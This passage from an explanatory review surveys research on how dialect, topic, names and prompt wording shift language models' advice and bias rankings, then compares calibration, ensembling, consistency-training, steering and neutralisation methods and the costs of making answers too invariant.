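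OLMo 2 provides the clearest evidence that a cue can change answers without any apparent inference about race. It never classified a dialect user as Black, but dialect affected its advice more than it affected either other model's. Its salary recommendations fell by 8%, and its "yes" answers in the other two tasks became 4% and 8% more common. Reading level explains very little of this. In the regression, OLMo 2 recommended about $400 less for each grade the reading level fell, so the dialect's lower reading level should have reduced salaries by about $260. An 8% drop in a $90,000 salary is $7,200. Some other feature of the dialect, which the study does not identify, must matter much more. It's also possible that the model associates the dialect with Black speakers internally but doesn't report this when asked.

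### Topics of conversation

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) looked for features of earlier conversations that change later advice. They tested three open models by placing more than 34,000 real conversations before questions about health, law, benefits, politics and salary. Where demographic groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000.

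Conversation topic was generally the best predictor of the models' advice. The models recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about budget travel or looking for work. They were also more likely to recommend seeing a doctor after a conversation about pets, for no obvious reason. In one of the two collections of conversations, a regression in which topic was the main predictor explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice.

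The effect was smaller in the other collection, which had broader topic categories. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to two users.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic received recommendations almost $1,500 apart. Changing the group added at most $14 to this difference and changing the topic added more than $170, so most of the variation comes from other features of the conversations.

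A topic can produce a gap between groups even if the model infers nothing about them. If the model treats everyone who discusses topic t alike, with an average recommendation of Y(t), then the gap between groups A and B is

gap = Σ_t [P(t | A) − P(t | B)] × Y(t)

Suppose 20% of younger users and 5% of older users have discussed looking for work, and doing so lowers the recommended salary by $1,000. Recommendations for younger users will then be $150 lower on average. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger users discussed job searches more often and received slightly lower recommendations. But topic is only part of the explanation, since adding it to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic attributes by about 14%.

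### Longer answers and a missing dialect

Tonneau and colleagues restricted every answer to "yes", "no" or a single number, which makes answers easy to compare but excludes differences in tone or explanation. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that the choice of cue also matters in open-ended writing. In two open models, stated identity and dialect generally had opposite effects on refusals, similarity to a reference text and negative tone. Most of the replies they counted as refusals were requests for more information or similar evasions, not appeals to a safety policy. They used only one phrasing for each dialect, so part of the effect could come from that phrasing.

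Both studies compare African American English with standard English, which people of every race write. The resulting gap therefore combines any effect of race with the effect of non-standard English in general. Adding a dialect associated with White speakers, such as Appalachian English, would help separate these effects, but it would also suggest a region and perhaps a social class.

Tonneau and colleagues studied only American users of two races and two genders, which also limits how far their results apply. They turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to save money, and the model might respond differently to a cue when it reasons first.

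### Names and labels in persona prompts

The choice of cue also matters in persona prompting, where the model answers as a member of a group instead of advising one. Researchers use it to simulate survey respondents or predict how different people would label a text. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2024), Beck, Schuff and colleagues tested this kind of prompting with seven models on seven datasets. They found that demographic descriptions changed the models' answers and could improve accuracy, but advised using them with care.

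Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared ways of describing a person in a prompt. Some prompts used a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", and others a label, such as "a Hispanic woman". The prompts also varied in whether they used "You are…", "Think of…", or a short interview in which the person states their race and gender. Five open models wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender.

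To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas. Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words. In one extreme case, OLMo 2 32B was prompted in English to think of a Hispanic person, described by a label, and almost 99% of its self-descriptions were not in English. When names replaced labels in the same format, all the Hispanic self-descriptions were in English.

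Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format and regard names as promising. Names reduced stereotypes, but in a second test they did not bring the opinions of OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate model, closer to the real group's than labels did. The models answered opinion questions from American surveys, and the researchers measured the distance between their answers and the real group's. For OLMo 2 7B, the average distance was 0.14 with names in every format. With labels, it was 0.14 for direct instructions and 0.12 in the interview format, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

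A likely reason is that names convey the group only weakly, as in the study by Tonneau and colleagues. A model that misses the cue will produce fewer stereotypes, but it will also miss real differences of opinion. In one case, a model read a surname common among Black Americans as French and described a history enthusiast from Paris.

### Rankings of biased models

The wording of a test can change which models look most biased, even when the groups and questions stay the same. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) tested 26 open models on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds a sentence that identifies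 the secretary.

For questions that don't give enough information to answer, the bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that contradict the stereotype. When the question does supply the answer, the score compares accuracy on cases that fit the stereotype with accuracy on cases that contradict it. Hida and colleagues calculated both scores under ten prompt formats, which varied in their instructions and in whether the option letters were capitalized.

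They compared rankings using Kendall's τ. If two formats put C pairs of models in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

and the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. On gender questions without enough information, τ ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for different pairs of formats. At 0.43, more than a quarter of all pairs of models change places. On questions that supplied the answer, the lowest τ was −0.09, which means that slightly more than half the pairs were reversed. Adding four worked examples raised the lowest values to 0.53 and 0.51.

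Some of this instability is less serious than it seems, because models with nearly equal bias scores easily swap ranks. Hida and colleagues also used log-likelihood scoring, which can exaggerate the effect of format. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters or reasoned at length. Even so, a bias ranking based on one prompt format would be unreliable for models like these.

### What an audit should report

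The right cues depend on the application. A chatbot that stores names and past conversations needs to be tested with both, while names and colleges matter more for a program that screens résumés. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that occur in real use and reporting both the result for each cue and the range. An average across cues could hide gaps that go in opposite directions.

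For each cue, the audit should also report how often the model infers the intended group, and how the cue changes the prompt's length, reading level and topic. Researchers can hold some of these prompt features constant. For one set of conversations, Tonneau and colleagues matched users from different groups who had started with the same request. Researchers studying dialect could add a control with misspelled standard text, as Bui and colleagues did for German.

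The audit should also include a neutral cue of similar length as a placebo, such as the user's favourite colour. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (2024) tested four models with cultural and non-cultural cues, and both kinds significantly changed the answers of every model except GPT-4. The audit also needs repeated runs, and correlating the shifts between cues requires a separate set of no-cue runs for each cue.

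The margin of error should reflect the number of names or conversations as well as the number of responses. With five conversations per group, a million responses still provide only five examples of how people in that group write. Reporting gaps in dollars or percentage points, as well as their statistical significance, also helps. The auditor should repeat the test with several wordings of the instruction and report whether the gap stays in the same direction.

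## Ways to reduce sensitivity

An audit can show that a model's answers depend on the wording, language or style of a prompt, but reducing that dependence is a separate step. Contextual calibration and order search, described earlier, mainly address sensitivity to the examples in a prompt. Other methods apply to many kinds of prompt change. Some combine the answers to several versions of a prompt, which adds computation to every request. Others retrain the model, which takes more computation at the start but adds none to later requests.

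The easiest remedy is to write a clearer prompt. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that those with higher average performance also gave more stable results. They attribute this to specialist terms and explicit instructions. The advice is sensible, but part of the link is mathematical, because a prompt that scores near 100% has little room to vary.

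### Combining answers to several versions of a prompt

In paraphrase ensembling, a system rewrites the user's prompt several times, sends each version to the model, and returns the most common answer. This reduces the effect of the wording as well as run-to-run noise, whereas voting over repeated runs of the original prompt reduces only the noise.

Taking a majority vote over several paraphrases of a question can make a model's answers more consistent, but it can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under 80% of possible wordings. If two users each pick a wording at random, there is a 32% chance that only one of them will get the right answer. If the system instead takes a vote over five random paraphrases for each user, that chance falls to 11%, and accuracy rises to 94%. But suppose the model is right under only 40% of wordings and makes the same mistake under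 the rest. Voting then lowers accuracy to 32%, and users get the same answer more often only because more of them get the wrong one.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several remedies for formatting sensitivity on 52 tasks. They used eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters and ten formats per task. Averaging the answer probabilities over several formats significantly reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy. One bad format could pull down the average.

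A majority vote is less vulnerable to this and doesn't require token probabilities. On ten of the tasks, voting cut the average spread from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1, with almost no change in accuracy. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Some of the original spread may have been run-to-run noise, which voting also reduces. Because voting needs no training, it should also work on new tasks, but a vote over five versions takes five times as much compute as a single answer.

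Batch Calibration was the most effective method for the small models. It corrects for a preference for particular labels by using the model's average log-probability for each label over a batch of B inputs:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − (1/B) Σ_i log P(y | x_i)

Batch Calibration needs almost no extra computation. Accuracy rose in all eight models, and the spread fell significantly in six. Like domain-context calibration, however, it can wrongly treat a label that is common in the data as a sign of bias. It ranked slightly ahead of ordinary few-shot prompting on balanced data, but behind it when Seleznyov and colleagues changed the data so that 90% of examples had the same label. The method also works only for classification and requires token probabilities.

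### Training on many phrasings

A model might need less correction if its training included several phrasings of each instruction. PAFT, a 2025 method, uses a commercial language model to write the paraphrases. The target model then trains on one phrasing for a fixed number of steps before moving to the next. The training objective is unchanged, so the target model only has to predict the right answer under each phrasing.

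PPCL adds a penalty when equivalent prompts produce different output distributions. Let p and q be the distributions for two phrasings, averaged over the tokens of the correct answer, and let m be the midpoint (p + q)/2. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence defined earlier. If the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 under one phrasing and 0.6 under the other, and "Negative" the rest, the penalty is about 0.06. It is 0 if the distributions match. The total loss is the ordinary prediction loss plus λ times this penalty, so λ sets how much the training values consistency.

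CoIN works on the model's internal representations instead. Each training group contains a prompt, a rephrased version of it, and two prompts that contain a different example. One of these two uses the same phrasing as the original. If h is the hidden state for the original prompt, h⁺ the state for its rephrasing and h⁻ a state for one of the others, the added loss is

−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

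Here sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the two phrasings of one example are close together and the other example is far away, even if that other example shares the original's wording.

### Conflicts between phrasings during training

In his master's thesis, Sadrieh studied how models learn from several phrasings at once. Training adjusts each parameter according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. He calculated a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. For 57% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 63% in the 8-billion-parameter version, the gradients from at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions.

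The conflict is milder than these figures suggest. If the gradient directions were random, about 94% of parameters would show a conflict with five phrasings, roughly the average number in the training data. The actual gradients agreed much more than random ones would, and averaging them reduced their size by only about a fifth.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for merging separately trained models. It first sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each phrasing's gradient to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining values across phrasings and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three phrasings give a parameter gradients of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2, an ordinary average is +0.23, while Prompt-TIES uses +0.45. A second version, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% of the entries at random in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

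Training on several phrasings takes about five times as many steps as training on one. Merging also requires enough memory to hold a gradient for every phrasing.

### Results on tasks outside the training data

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, which covered different kinds of task and had their own prompt templates. He trained all the parameters of the two small models. For the two 8-billion-parameter models he used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

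In each table cell, the first number is the average score out of 100, based on word overlap with the correct answer. The second is the variance across phrasings, calculated on a scale from 0 to 1 for examples the model could solve under at least one phrasing.

| Training method | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
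| All phrasings, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| PAFT's schedule | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

Shuffling all the phrasings together improved the average score in every model but did little to reduce variance in most of them. Prompt-TIES nearly halved the variance in the two small models, though it scored about 2 points lower than shuffling in Llama and less than 1 point lower in Qwen. It had no such advantage in the larger models. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA's added matrices don't share a common set of coordinates, so merging their gradients entry by entry works poorly. But the larger models differ from the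 small ones in both size and training method, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

The improvement in the small models also depends on how answers are scored. When the models only had to rank a list of possible answers, switching from shuffling to Prompt-TIES reduced the variance from 0.165 to 0.151 in Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 in Qwen. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the models write their answers. Sadrieh argues that writing an answer is closer to real use, which is true of most applications.

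Sadrieh also compared the models' answers on six questions where the shuffled Llama model had varied most. The model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to four of them under every phrasing, though one of those answers was wrong. This is weak evidence, because answers to questions chosen for their extreme variance under one model will usually vary less under another.

PPCL and CoIN seem to have failed for different reasons. In the Llama models, PPCL made the output distributions more alike on the tasks used for training, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN brought representations together at the last token of the correct answer, which a model doesn't have when it answers a real question. Sadrieh applied the loss at the end of the prompt instead. The representations lined up as intended, but the variance did not improve, and the small Qwen model's score fell by 4.4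 points.

Sadrieh tuned PPCL's λ on only one model, so a more careful search might improve its results. His significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The merging results come from one thesis on small models and need replication before anyone relies on them for a frontier model.

Seleznyov and colleagues independently found that varied training data improves accuracy more than stability. They used LoRA to train their eight models on prompts in varied formats. Accuracy rose well above ordinary few-shot prompting, but the spread fell significantly in only one model. Adding a Jensen–Shannon penalty made both accuracy and spread worse than training on varied formats alone. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below few-shot prompting, so the gains depended heavily on familiar tasks.

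### Steering answers from one language towards another

Translations of a question can serve as another set of equivalent prompts. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He focused on questions that the model answered differently in English and the other language.

The simplest method was a persona prompt. The second was a form of activation steering. Manev paired an answer that the model preferred in English with one it preferred in the other language, and averaged the difference between their hidden states over many such pairs. If v is that average and α a chosen strength, the method replaces a hidden state h with

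h′ = h + αv

He searched all 48 layers and 15 strengths to find the best setting. A third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained a small adapter to make the answer preferred in the other language more likely than the one preferred in English.

The table shows the distance between the English answers and those in the target language for the answer pairs that gave the clearest results.

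| Target language | No change | Persona prompt | Activation steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

All three methods moved the answers in the intended direction, although the changes for Spanish were not statistically significant. Large differences remained in every case. The persona prompt worked best and needed no training or search.

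Manev also checked whether the methods changed answers about ordinary facts that needed no correction. The persona prompt and DPO changed these answers very little. Activation steering did more damage. With one Spanish setting, it moved 234 subjects further from the target answers and only 58 closer.

To test transfer, Manev wrote 50 everyday scenarios for each language, each offering one option typical of the target culture and one typical of English-speaking countries. Without any intervention, the model chose the target culture's option 32.7% of the time. The persona prompt raised this to 86.0%, while activation steering and DPO barely changed it. A model told to take a German perspective can be expected to choose German options, so the more useful finding is that the other two methods had learned something specific to the factual questions.

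None of these methods ensures that the model's answers are correct, even if they become more consistent. If the German answer is wrong, successfully steering the English answer towards it will reproduce the error. Steering can also make all languages consistent only if someone chooses a common target language, and choosing German over Bulgarian would be hard to justify.

### Training on a consensus of languages

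Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, set the training target by consensus among a model's answers in different languages. They address cases such as a user described as British who asks an ambiguous question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. Because the user's identity is explicit, they regard the change as a failure to follow instructions.

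C-3PO starts by asking the model a multiple-choice question in eight languages, without mentioning any country. The most common answer becomes the consensus if at least two languages share it and no other answer ties with it, so no human has to decide which answer is right. For a language that gave a different answer, training teaches the model to prefer the consensus to its original choice. For a language that already agreed, training uses a random other option as the rejected answer. Training uses DPO, with all eight translations of a question in the same batch.

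The researchers measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement between languages, and P_e is the rate expected from how often the model chooses each option overall. A model that always picked option A would therefore get no credit for consistency. Unreadable replies count as disagreements.

| Model | κ before training | κ after C-3PO |
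|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.405 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.484 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 | 0.658 |

These results are for new questions in the same eight languages. When the prompt also stated the user's nationality, training still raised the average κ by 0.05 to 0.09. Agreement also rose for free-text answers in 29 of 30 comparisons. This is better evidence of transfer than there is for PPCL, but the test set came from only 79 base questions. Resck and colleagues also did not measure consistency in languages outside the training set.

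### Removing demographic style from a prompt

A system can also try to remove cues about the user from a prompt before the model processes it. Zhong and colleagues had one language model rephrase each prompt several times and passed the results through a "neutralizer", which removes demographic terms and features of style. A second model answered the cleaned prompts. They then sorted the answers into four clusters by meaning and compared how often each group's prompts produced answers in each cluster.

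Neutralising open-ended prompts and generating several answers reduced the largest divergence between groups from 0.28 to 0.22, and many of the others to 0.17 or below. On an income-prediction task, a majority vote over paraphrases reduced the largest divergence from 0.16 to about 0.09. Some of the remaining divergence may be sampling noise.

Voting reduced the divergence, but it is unclear whether it also made the predictions more accurate, because the researchers report only one set of accuracies for the income task, ranging from 60% to 75% by group. The method also still needs to be tested on prompts from real users.

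Neutralising a prompt can delete part of the request. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, "Jewish physicist" becomes "physicist". That may be harmless in a question about a physics result, but it would ruin a request for a list of Jewish physicists who fled Germany in the 1930s.

### The cost of too much invariance

Every method that makes answers more alike carries the same risk. Suppose someone uses PPCL to train a model on two versions of the earlier question about beer, one from a user in Germany and one from a user in the United States. If the model confidently answers 16 and 21, both answers are right, but the Jensen–Shannon penalty is at its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. The model could reduce the penalty to zero by giving both users the same number. This would increase the ordinary prediction loss, but with a large enough λ, the reduction in the penalty would outweigh that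 increase.

Similarly, in medicine, a neutralizer that removed a patient's age and sex would delete details that matter in the earlier example of abdominal pain. A vote over versions with different patient details would favour whichever diagnosis was most common among them. Developers can avoid both problems by making sure the variants differ only in wording. Sadrieh tested PPCL and CoIN only on templates with the same expected answer for every example.

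C-3PO provides the clearest measurement of such a loss. After training, Llama-3.1-8B matched the culture of a stated nationality in 43.1% of its answers, down from 49.9%. Its accuracy on a test of cultural knowledge fell from 69.8% to 62.0% for the countries covered in training, and from 62.2% to 56.7% for other countries. The losses were much smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Qwen. According to Resck and colleagues, a variant with a softer definition of consensus recovered most of Llama's losses.

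A model can also become more consistent while ignoring who the user is. If it gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in all eight languages, its answers agree perfectly across languages. The consensus answers used in training leaned further towards the United States, by up to 4.1 percentage points, but in the trained models' own answers, no country's share changed by more than 1.2 points.

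None of these studies tested whether training for consistency worsens answers about local law or individual patients. A developer could check by running a two-part test like that of Wang and colleagues before and after training, with some pairs of prompts that differ only in wording, language or style and others that differ in the user's country, age or medical history. For cultural questions, Resck and colleagues recommend training for consistency only where an explicit description of the user settles which culture's answer is expected.
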